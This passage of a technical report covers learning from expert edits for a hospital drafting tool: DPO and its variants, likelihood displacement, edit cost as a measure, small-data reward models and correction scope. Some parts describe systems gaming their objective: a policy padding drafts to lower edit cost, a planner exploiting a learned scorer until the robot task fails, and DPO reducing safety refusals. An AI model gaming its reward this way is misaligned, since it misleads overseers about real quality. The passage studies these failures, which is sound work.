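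They also assume that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least γ of producing the best response in a single edit. A thorough editor has a high γ. Under these assumptions, editing reduces the total variation distance between the policy's outputs and the ideal policy's by at least a fraction γ. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If γ is 0.3 and the drafts are 0.5 from the ideal, the edited texts are at most 0.35 from it.

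Their theorem on imitation follows from this. With enough data, the policy can match the edited texts as closely as the team likes, but more data won't remove the error left in the edited texts themselves. Imitation therefore works best when editors are thorough or the drafts are already good. The team can reduce the error by deploying the new policy, collecting edits of its outputs and imitating those. Repeating this lowers the bound on the distance from 0.35 to 0.25 and then to 0.17, although in their analysis each round needs about twice as many edits as the one before.

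DPO has no such remaining error. Its theorem doesn't involve γ, because a small improvement shows which text is better just as a large one does. DPO does need pairs that cover the differences between the policies under consideration, and the number of pairs required rises steeply if those policies can differ greatly from the original.

The theorem for the cost model doesn't use the balance equation. This approach works best when edit cost is a simple function, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and the original policy already writes good outputs sometimes. All three theorems give an amount of data that is enough, but a method may need far less in practice. The theorems are a rough guide to when each signal is likely to fail.

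### A test with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues tested these ideas on summarising articles and writing emails, two tasks from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues. Each type of source document had a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The policy, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had to infer the preferences from edits. A larger model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, simulated the user.

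They collected 20,000 examples for summarisation and 10,000 for email, once with a "strong" user who applied every preference on the list and once with a "weak" user who applied only some. They then tested each policy for 200 rounds, always with the strong user. The table gives the average edit cost, where lower is better. Edit cost is divided by the length of the draft, so it can exceed 1 if the user adds more than the draft contained.

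| Method | Summaries, strong user in training | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and imitation losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choosing among the trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

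The summary results support the theorem on imitation. Imitating a strong user's edits cut the amount of editing needed by almost half, while imitating a weak user's edits barely changed it. In email, having a weak user made little difference. DPO beat imitation on both sets of emails, but on summaries with a strong user it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. This is probably because policies trained with DPO, alone or in the combined loss, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off outputs once they had repeated 200 characters in a row, but a user would still have had to delete the repetition before the cut.

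Adding the imitation loss to DPO reduced the cost from 1.08 to 0.21, the largest improvement in the experiment. It didn't help with email, and with the weak user it did much worse than DPO alone. Misra and colleagues suspect the problem was the weight on the imitation loss. They chose it by how well the policy predicted held-out edits, which may be a poor guide to how much editing the policy's own outputs will need.

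Since no loss won everywhere, they also let a bandit algorithm choose. A bandit repeatedly picks one of several options and uses the results to make later picks. Here the options were the policies trained by imitation, by DPO and by the combined loss. After trying each once, the algorithm picks the policy with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α √(log t / N)

where t is the current round, N is the number of times it has used that policy, and α sets how much it explores. Suppose α is 0.5 and, by round 100, policy A has averaged 0.30 over 80 uses and policy B 0.40 over 20. Their values are 0.18 and 0.16, so the algorithm picks B, whose average is still uncertain.

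The bandit was not the best method in any column, because it used some rounds on the weaker policies. But its largest gap to the best method was only 0.16, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for DPO. The combined loss also had a largest gap of 0.16, so the experiment doesn't show that the bandit adds anything to it. The results were similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, played the user at test time. Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost-based method, so its theorem has no experimental support.

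These datasets are very large for expert review. The hospital's specialists open about 50 drafts a week, so they would need nearly eight years to produce 20,000 examples. The users were language models, which edit differently from people. When Gao, Taymanov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit directly, it changed even responses that already met the preferences, so they made it check first whether any edit was needed. The hidden preferences were also almost entirely about style, whereas clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly change facts. The experiment is fair evidence that no single loss is safe in every setting, but it doesn't show which one a hospital should use for 120 corrections.

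### When draft and edit are nearly identical

DPO can make both texts in a pair less likely, because its loss depends on the gap between their rewards, which can widen even as both probabilities fall. This weakness matters particularly for corrections. In the table below, β is 0.1 and the middle columns show how much training has changed the log-probability of each text.

| | Edited text | Draft | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss | APO-zero loss |
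|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Edited text rises, draft falls | +5 | −5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| Both fall | −10 | −20 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.15 |

The DPO loss is the same in the last two rows, even though the policy in the last row has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the cardiologist's text. The other two losses are designed to prevent this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred text's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to texts that are just as good, but the probability can also move to texts with the opposite meaning.

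They showed this by training small models with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of one-word answers. In one case, the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never". OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain this using the vector that a model has for each word in its output layer. A DPO update favours words whose vectors point in the direction "preferred minus rejected". "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction removes most of it, including much of the negative meaning. The remaining direction may be closer to "Yes" than to "No".

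For longer texts, the similarity that matters is between the vectors the model computes as it reads. If h(y) is the sum of these vectors over all the tokens of a text, Razin and colleagues' score is

CHES = ⟨h(y′), h(y)⟩ − ‖h(y′)‖²

where the first term is an inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. When Razin and colleagues sorted ordinary preference pairs by this score, the pairs with higher scores caused more displacement in every model they tried. In high-scoring pairs the rejected text was often the longer one, so an expert who mainly shortens drafts may be producing risky pairs.

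Edit distance, by contrast, didn't predict displacement. This seems to contradict the idea that small edits are dangerous, but the data consisted of separately written answers, and even the closest of these presumably differed far more than a summary and its copy with one dose changed. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies attribute displacement to similar pairs, though they measure similarity in different ways. The same paper links displacement to DPO's tendency to lower performance in mathematics, where only a few answers are right. Most alternatives to a correct dose are also wrong.

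Displacement can undo the behaviour that the data were meant to reinforce. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an imitation loss prevented the fall, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores worked better and raised the refusal rate well above its starting level. Filtering this heavily is hardly practical for the hospital, because it would keep only six of the 120 corrections.

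Changing the loss keeps all the data. DPO-Positive comes from a framework called Smaug, which *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes as a response to DPO's poor results on pairs with small edit distances. It subtracts a penalty from the reward gap whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the original policy:

penalty = βλ · max(0, log (πref(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x)))

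With λ = 1, as in the table, the penalty cancels the whole benefit of letting the probabilities of both texts fall. A larger λ would make the result in that row worse than no training.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the right loss depends on how good the preferred texts are. If they are better than what the policy writes, training should make them more likely. If the policy has already overtaken them, training should make both texts less likely, and the rejected one most of all. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) has a version for each case:

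APO-zero loss = −σ(r(x, y′)) + σ(r(x, y))

APO-down loss = σ(r(x, y′)) − σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))

An expert's correction of the current policy's draft normally belongs to the first case, so APO-zero is the natural choice. Old corrections may belong to the second case if the policy has improved since they were made. CH-Wang and colleagues got better results from their edits with APO-down than with DPO, perhaps because their model had already learned to imitate the final rewrites.

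D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the losses on 32,000 revisions. They had GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama on the pairs of original and revised answers. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, APO-zero raised the score by 7.65 points and DPO by 0.55. Those figures are for the best of 18 saved versions of each model, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. Averaged over all 18, APO-zero gained 2.93 points and DPO lost 1.68. On a second set of questions, the averages were closer, with APO-zero gaining 4.39 points and DPO 2.77.

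When GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers instead of revising the old ones, DPO on those pairs lost 5 points even at its best. Similar pairs therefore have an advantage as well as a risk, because the two texts have fewer irrelevant differences that the policy could learn by mistake. But the "minimal" revisions still changed about 1,100 characters on average, so the results may not hold for corrections that change a single digit.

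Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO-Positive scored 53.6% and plain DPO 49.8%, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding an imitation loss largely stopped the preferred text's probability from falling, although the study had no run without that loss for comparison. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), adding an imitation loss roughly halved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on a general preference dataset, from 9.37 to 4.25 on one measure and from 16.77 to 8.45 on another. Preventing displacement therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy. A team that trains on small edits should at least track the probability of the edited texts separately,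 because the DPO loss can improve while those texts become less likely.

### What edit cost leaves out

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues use edit distance to measure the user's effort, which works reasonably well when most of the work is typing. But edit distance is a poor measure of how bad a draft was. Suppose three of the hospital's drafts are 300 words each. In draft A, the cardiologist changes one dose. In draft B, she rewrites a 90-word paragraph because she dislikes the style. In draft C, she corrects two symptoms and trims a sentence.

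| Draft | Words changed | Edit cost | Severity points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one wrong dose | 1 | 0.003 | 100 |
| B: a paragraph in a clumsy style | 90 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C: two wrong symptoms and a wordy sentence | 12 | 0.04 | 21 |

B's edit cost is 90 times A's, so a policy trained to reduce edit cost gains far more by polishing paragraphs than by getting doses right. The theory behind the preference pair has the same problem because it uses negative edit cost as the score. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.003 gives the corrected dose only a 51% chance of being preferred, although any cardiologist would always choose it.

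The last column shows one possible remedy, with invented weights. Each separate change gets 100 points if it fixes an error that could have seriously harmed the patient, 10 if the error would have misled the next doctor, and 1 if it concerned only wording, however many words it involved. Draft A is now the worst and B the best. If the team divides the points by 100 and uses the result as the cost, the chance that the corrected dose is preferred rises above 99.9%.

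Someone has to assign the grades, and a large weight magnifies the effect of every grading mistake. If six of the 120 corrections fix dangerous doses and the other 114 fix wording, the six account for 84% of the points. The cost model would then learn mostly from six cases, and one mislabelled edit could distort it badly. Smaller weights, such as 10, 3 and 1, would make training steadier but understate the danger of a wrong dose.

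Severity can also go into the preference loss. A variant of DPO called ODPO requires the preferred text to lead by a set offset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − offset)

If the edited text leads by 1 and there is no offset, the loss is 0.31. With an offset of 2 for a dangerous error, the loss is 1.31, so training keeps widening the gap. On the mathematics problems in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ODPO scored 1.4 points below plain DPO, well within the noise, so the offset is worth adding only if the grades are informative. The offset also makes displacement more of a concern, because a wrong dose usually differs from the right one by a few characters and the offset pushes hardest on those pairs.

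Edit cost has other faults that severity grades don't fix. Levenshtein distance counts moving a 20-word sentence to another paragraph as 40 changes (20 deletions and 20 insertions). It also leaves out the time spent working out a correction. Looking up the right dose may take ten minutes, while changing it takes one second. Because Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft, a policy can also lower its edit cost by padding. A draft that needs 12 changes has an edit cost of 0.04 at 300 words and 0.02 at 600, if the specialist is too busy to delete the extra text.

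## Fitting a reward model to few and uneven corrections

The hospital's team has only 120 corrections to train on, whichever loss it chooses. Hardly any come from paediatrics, and most change only a small part of a summary. More corrections from the same specialists would increase the total, but there would still be too few from paediatrics, and most of each summary would still be unmarked.

A small total leaves a lot to luck. If the specialists had happened to open a different 400 drafts, the team would have different corrections and a somewhat different reward model. Statisticians call this variance, and it affects even a simple count. The paediatrician corrected 10 of the 20 summaries she opened, so the 95% interval for the share of drafts that need correcting runs from about 27% to 73%. Cardiology's 70 out of 280 gives a range of roughly 20% to 30%. Testing suffers as well. If the reward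 model ranks eight of ten held-out paediatric pairs correctly, its true accuracy could be anything from 44% to 97%. (All these ranges assume that the specialists opened drafts at random, which they didn't.)

Poor coverage of one area is a different problem. The team could collect another thousand cardiology corrections and still learn nothing about children's doses, which depend on body weight. The reward model would still score paediatric summaries, and the team couldn't tell which scores were guesses unless it also estimated the model's uncertainty.

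Coverage of people matters too. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, studied a reward model that learns from m raters, each of whom judges n pairs. For any fixed model, they bounded the gap between its average loss on the training data and its average loss across everyone who might use it:

gap ≤ (1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))]

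V₁ is how much the loss varies within one person's judgements, V₂ is how much it varies between people, and g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. More judgements per person shrink V₁/n but don't change V₂, so closing the gap requires more raters. With the hospital's three specialists and a δ of 5%, the bound never falls below 0.82, on a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, however many drafts each of them reviews. The real gap may be much smaller, but with only one specialist per department, the team can't distinguish a department's standards from one doctor's preferences.

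### When the expert fixes only part of an output

Suppose the cardiologist corrects the dose in a ten-part summary and leaves the other nine parts alone. Those parts may be correct, or she may not have read them. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) analyzes how much a system can learn from this kind of feedback. In each round, the system shows the expert an output with c parts. The expert either accepts the whole output or corrects one wrong part. The system then adopts a rule that fits all the feedback so far.

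How much the tool learns from a correction can depend heavily on which omission the cardiologist fixes. Suppose a summary could mention ten test results, some more alarming than others, and she wants all ten. The tool mentions every result above some threshold of alarm, but it has to learn the threshold from her corrections, and at first it mentions none. After each correction, it lowers the threshold just enough to include the result she added. If she always adds the most alarming missing result, the tool gains one result per round and still omits half of them after five rounds. If she adds the least alarming one, the tool includes the other nine immediately. A random choice would fix about half of the omissions in the first round, on average. Most experts would presumably start with the most alarming omission, which teaches the tool the least in this example.

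Dasgupta and Luby proved that the system learns eventually, whatever the expert chooses to fix. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that makes a mistake in no more than a share ε of outputs within

2c · (2 ln(|H|/δ) / ε + 1)

reviews, where |H| is the number of rules it is choosing among. An expert who keeps fixing the same kind of error runs out of it, because the system never repeats a mistake she has corrected, and she then has to turn to the others. With ten parts, 1,000 possible rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, the limit is about 4,000 reviews, ten times what the hospital has. Most experts would be more helpful than the worst case, but a neural network also has far more than 1,000 rules to choose from. Dasgupta and Luby show that some problems really do need a number of reviews proportional to c/ε. They also describe a version that changes its rule at most 4c times, which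 suits a team that can't retrain after every correction. It needs up to about twice as many reviews.

The theorem does not rely on any inference from the parts an expert leaves alone while fixing another. But it assumes that an accepted output is right in every part and that the expert never makes a mistake, and neither assumption is safe on a busy ward. The translators in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment missed errors that read smoothly, even though they were paid to look for them.

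Training on the preference pair avoids guessing about the nine parts she didn't change. Those parts appear in both versions of the summary, so they mostly cancel out of the comparison.

### A reward model built from writers' edits

The fullest published example of a reward model trained on expert edits comes from creative writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used LAMP, a collection of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, with about eight edits to each. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and cover fiction and non-fiction. Each has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One paragraph went from 3.3 to 7.0.

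They trained on 1,000 of these edits and turned each into four examples. In two, the model sees both versions, once in each order, and predicts which is better. In the other two, it sees a single version and predicts its score. The score examples use squared error as the loss, so a 7 from this model is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, which is meaningful only relative to other scores.

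Their best model was a small one, ModernBERT-Large, a 400-million-parameter network that processes text but doesn't generate it. They fine-tuned all its weights and tested it on 4,729 judgements from five datasets, most of which include each pair twice, once in each order. Guessing would score 50%. The table compares the model's accuracy on each dataset with that of Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that wasn't trained on the edits.

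| Dataset | What it compares | Who chose the winner | Judgements | Reward model | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors against AI | Nobody (the author always wins) | 1,120 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Art or Artifice | Short stories, by AI or from the *New Yorker* | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions of them | Professional writers | 1,206 | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
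| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors against students imitating them | Nobody (the author always wins) | 300 | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | AI against AI | Members of the public | 1,959 | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | | | 4,729 | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The 74.3% is an unweighted average of the five rows. Weighting every judgement equally would give 70.0%. The reward model's lead over o3 comes entirely from Synthetic Mirror and the LAMP test set, which belongs to the same collection as the model's training data. On the other three datasets, o3 did as well or better. So the model learned a lot from a thousand edits about edits of the same kind but, judging by these figures, not much about writing in general. Its score on the public's votes was no better than chance, although no other model did well there either.

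The quality scores also helped. The same network averaged 67.7% when trained only to choose between the two versions and 73.4% when trained only on the scores. The hospital has no such scores, so 67.7% is the fairer guide for it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 70B, which averaged only 57.6% on the pairs. They then asked two professional writers for five sample explanations of why one paragraph was better than another, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write similar rationales for the whole training set. Adding these to the model's input during training raised its average to 70.2%, even without rationales at test time. This seems to get more out of each edit with little extra expert work, though more than half of the gain comes from Art or Artifice, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 80.5% on just 72 distinct pairs of stories. On the LAMP test set, which is closest to the task of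 judging corrections, accuracy rose by only 3.2 points.

The reward model also picked revisions that professional writers tended to prefer. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts. Versions of the same models that had learned from the writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model chose the best. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the chosen one, with three writers judging each set. The chosen revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the model's ordering 66% of the time overall, 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point, and only 55% when they differed by half a point or less. A team could therefore trust large differences in score and send drafts with close scores to an expert.

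### Better writing or just human writing?

In all 1,000 training pairs, a person had edited the preferred version but not the other. A reward model could do well on such data by learning to recognise human writing, without learning anything about quality.

Pangram's results give some idea of how well that shortcut would work. Pangram wasn't trained to judge quality, yet it averaged 65.0%, slightly ahead of o3. It also got every pair in Synthetic Mirror right, so the reward model's 99.8% on that dataset is not evidence of literary judgement. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and Pangram 56.2%.

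The LAMP test set is a better test because people edited some of the versions and a model edited others. On it, the reward model beat the detector, Pangram, 72.6% to 56.5%, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The reward model could still be using the shortcut, though. Pangram may be poor at detecting a few human phrases in an AI paragraph, and a model trained on a thousand such examples could be much better at it.

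Humans wrote both texts in each Style Mimic pair, so the reward model could not choose between them by detecting AI writing. It still picked the award-winning author's text 67.3% of the time, while Pangram was close to chance. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that the model learned something about quality, but it rests on 150 pairs and on the assumption that the award-winning author always wrote the better paragraph. The result also holds only for the small network. The Llama model trained on the same pairs picked the award-winning author's text 35.6% of the time, and 43.0% with rationales.

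The writers' rankings are also encouraging, because AI had written all three texts in each set. Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the original edits one at a time and found that each edit raised the median score by 0.2, although the model had not been trained on half-edited paragraphs. This second result proves little, because each edit replaces some machine-written words with human ones, so a detector of human writing would probably give higher scores too.

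The model probably learned both things, and a later version leans further towards the shortcut. The original's training data contained no first-rate human prose, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. Nobody judged these paragraphs individually. When the prompts contained little detail, the retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6. This ranking may well be right, but the researchers had trained the model to give human writing at least 7.5, so its scores are weak evidence that the language models wrote worse.

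Other researchers deliberately build a reward from this contrast. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics (lists of criteria) that separate expert human text from a policy's current output as widely as possible. It then trains the policy on those rubrics and repeats the process until no gap remains. A rubric can still include a superficial difference, but a person can at least read the rubric and remove that criterion.

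The hospital can check its reward model with little work. The team takes summaries that the cardiologist has corrected, puts the wrong dose back, and leaves the rest of her wording unchanged. Both versions have her style, so a model that scores the correct dose higher can't be relying on style to do so. If the model scores the two equally, it has probably learned her writing style rather than her medical knowledge.

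### Making a little data go further

The simplest option is to put some corrections in the prompt of a general language model and ask it to judge. This worked poorly with older models. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average on the writing benchmark from 40.9% to 54.3%, and more examples didn't help. Newer models may do better, so this option is still worth spending an afternoon testing. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) suggests keeping a general model as the judge and using a few human annotations to adjust its ratings, since fine-tuning the judge is difficult when labels are scarce.

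If that isn't enough, the team can start from a general reward model that others have trained on public preference data. Such a model has already learned that a summary should answer the request and make sense, so it only has to learn from the corrections what is specific to the hospital. But a general model isn't good enough on its own. Skywork, a leading general reward model, scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but only 60.5% on the writing benchmark.

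The next decision is how much of the model to change. With 120 corrections, a cautious team would change very little. It can freeze the network, treat its last internal layer as a list of features φ(x, y), and train only the weights w that combine them into a score. This final layer is called the head. Training it is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution for the computer to find:

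loss = Σ −log σ(w · [φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)]) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

The sum is the Bradley–Terry loss over all the corrections, where y′ is the corrected version and y is the draft. The last term is a regularisation penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, w₀. A larger λ means the team puts more trust in the general model relative to its own corrections.

Suppose there is a single feature, its starting weight is zero, and the corrected version scores one higher than the draft on it. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the weight grows, so one correction could push the weight up indefinitely. With λ = 0.1, the weight settles at about 1.6, which gives the corrected version an 84% chance of being better. Ten corrections in the same direction would raise the weight to 3.4 and the chance to 97%.

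A head can work with very few labels if its features suit the task. Barreto and colleagues learned features from 60,829 comparisons by many simulated raters, then froze them and fitted a head for each new rater. With ten comparisons from the new rater, the model predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Larger heads with several layers did poorly, probably because ten examples are too few to determine so many weights. A head on features that ignored the differences between raters did no better than a model with no personal adjustment. The raters were also unusually simple. Each consistently liked or disliked 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs. A frozen network may have no feature that distinguishes a right dose from a wrong one, and adjusting the head's weights can't supply the missing feature.

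An adapter is a compromise for such cases. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the team freezes a large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a million weights, while two thin tables of width 8 have 16,384 in total, or 1.6% as many. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) combined a variant of LoRA with frozen lower layers in ModernBERT-Large. The resulting model scored 91.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, against 90.6% for a reward model with 70 billion parameters. However, the small model had the advantage of reading both answers side by side, and Pan didn't test the two techniques separately. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results favor full training, because their fully trained small network beat a 70-billion-parameter model with an adapter. A team should probably try both methods and compare them on corrections it has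 set aside.

None of this fixes the shortage of paediatric corrections, but the team could give the ten it has more weight in the loss. To make each department count in proportion to its share of the drafts, the team would weight each correction by that share divided by the department's share of the corrections.

| Department | Corrections | Share of drafts | Full weight per correction | Square root of full weight |
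|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 70 | 25% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Nephrology | 40 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Paediatrics | 10 | 50% | 6.00 | 2.45 |
| Equivalent number of equally weighted corrections | | | 36 | 92 |

With full weights, one paediatric correction counts as much as 14 from cardiology, so a single mistaken edit could do real damage. Full weighting also increases variance, leaving the team with the equivalent of only 36 corrections. This figure, in the last row, comes from a standard formula, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Taking square roots of the weights keeps the equivalent of 92 corrections and still raises paediatrics' share of the total weight from 8% to 23%. These weights correct only for the mix of departments. Weighting each draft by its propensity, the chance that anyone reviewed it, is a separate adjustment. No weighting scheme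 can help with a kind of patient for whom there are no corrections.

Synthetic pairs can fill some of these gaps. A program can take a paediatric summary that the specialist has approved, multiply a dose by ten or delete an allergy, and record the original as the better version. A few dozen approved or corrected summaries could produce hundreds of pairs, and a pharmacist could help choose realistic errors. Like the hospital's wrong-dose check, these pairs keep the writing style constant. However, the reward model learns from them only about errors that the team thought of. If the program's errors are cruder than the tool's, the model may learn to spot them but still miss the more plausible errors that the tool makes.

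### How accuracy grows with the number of labels

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) used an approach close to that of Barreto and colleagues, with a handful of shared reward functions and a personal set of weights for each user. In tests on simulated users, new users preferred the personalised responses to the original model's 77% of the time after giving 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20, so most of the benefit came early. A reward model that learned from one user alone needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well. Without regularisation, the results varied more between training runs.

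Twenty-eight volunteers also tried the method. After making 15 comparisons each, they preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. Their preferences were mostly matters of taste, such as formality or length, and the shared functions came from simulated users who had judged the same kinds of text. The hospital would need similar judgments of discharge summaries, perhaps from other hospitals, before 20 labels per specialist might be enough.

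With hundreds of labels, a personal reward model becomes more realistic. In *TIGER* (2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and language models served as additional raters. *TIGER* trained a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model on each researcher's ratings for 320 training queries. For all five raters, human and simulated, the model trained on a rater's own scores was the most accurate at ordering pairs of ideas by that rater's standards. In one comparison between two language-model raters, training on the other rater's scores lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Pooling several specialists' corrections can therefore also make a model less accurate for each specialist, though a team with only ten corrections from one of them has little choice but to pool.

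None of these studies counted expert corrections, which may provide more information per item than a choice or a rating. They also measured how well a model predicts judgements or picks responses, but a model that predicts well can still be unsafe to optimise against. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested this with a robot arm that had to open a drawer. The scorer learned from 300 comparisons made by one of the paper's authors and reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs with human labels, the best of any scorer in the study. A planner then used it to choose among possible movements. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner relied lightly on the scores, but in none of 20 when the planner searched harder for high scores, because the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

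Raising the number of human labels to 500 didn't help. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search became safe for the drawer task but still failed on a plate-sliding task. On a window-opening task, harder search helped at every number of labels. Held-out pairs resemble outputs that people have already judged, but training can move the policy toward outputs that nobody has judged. So a hospital that gets 97% on its own held-out corrections should still keep the policy close to the original and have specialists read what it writes.

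## How widely one correction should apply

Suppose the hospital's tool ends a heart patient's summary with advice to eat less salt and see a dietitian, and the cardiologist deletes the sentence. The patient may already have a dietitian. The cardiologist may give all her patients a leaflet on diet and want the advice kept out of cardiology summaries, or she may think it has no place in any discharge summary. Each explanation implies a different scope, which is the set of future cases the change should apply to.

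One deletion can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it equally well. Suppose the team considers them equally likely at first, and assumes that the cardiologist never deletes advice she wants but overlooks unwanted advice 30% of the time. If she leaves diet advice in the next cardiology draft she opens, the probability that her objection concerned only the one patient rises from 33% to 62.5%. If she does the same in another draft, it rises to 85%. But cardiology drafts can't show whether a rule applies to cardiology or to the whole hospital, since both rules predict the same edits there. Distinguishing them requires drafts from other departments, which other specialists review, and the paediatrician opened only 20 of her 2,000.

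The harm from a wrong guess also depends on whether the scope is too narrow or too wide. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 cardiology drafts contain diet advice. If the scope is too narrow, the cardiologist, who opens 28% of the drafts, will see the advice in about 84 more of them and can delete it again. If the scope is too wide, up to 300 patients lose advice they may need, and a reviewer can catch the mistake only by noticing that the advice is missing. A narrow scope is therefore safer for most deletions. For a correction that adds a missing allergy warning, a wide scope is probably safer.

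### Over-generalising from one comment

A model can apply a correction too widely even when the correction states its scope. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback of this kind, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. Models that learned to follow the feedback also changed their behaviour on requests it didn't cover. The paper's remedy, C3PO ("contextualized critiques with constrained preference optimization"), trains on three kinds of prompt. The examples below are for an invented rule, "leave out diet advice if the patient already has a dietitian".

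| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Summary for a heart patient who has a dietitian | To prefer an answer that follows the rule |
| Near scope | Summary for a heart patient who has no dietitian | To answer as before |
| Out of scope | Letter about a broken wrist | To answer as before |

GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the out-of-scope prompts come from a public collection. The model in training answers all of them as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Each original answer and its revision form a preference pair, and the full loss is

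loss = DPO loss (in-scope pairs) + λ₁ · imitation loss (out-of-scope answers) + λ₂ · imitation loss (near-scope answers)

The imitation terms train the model to keep giving its original answers. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero, but that raising λ₂ beyond 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less and barely reduced over-generalisation. A stricter constraint, which preserved the model's whole probability distribution on these prompts, also made it follow the feedback less.

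The researchers tested C3PO with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. In the table, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the largest possible change.

| Method | Follows the feedback in scope (higher is better) | Changes behaviour elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
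| Feedback in the prompt, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitation, plus examples from outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With C3PO, the model followed the correction somewhat less where it applied, but most of the unwanted change elsewhere disappeared. DPO on the in-scope pairs alone did badly on both measures, so teams that train only on corrected drafts may have the same problem. However, GPT-4 judged most of the answers, and the right-hand column counts differences in either direction, so ordinary variation between two answers also raises it. The model was also small and dates from 2023, and newer models may be better at telling when an instruction in their prompt applies.

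C3PO also needs a rule to start from. GPT-4 can invent emails to a boss and emails to a friend from a rule, but a deleted sentence doesn't come with one. Somebody at the hospital would have to write it, and if they guessed the scope wrong, the synthetic examples would reinforce the mistake.

### Separating defaults from refinements

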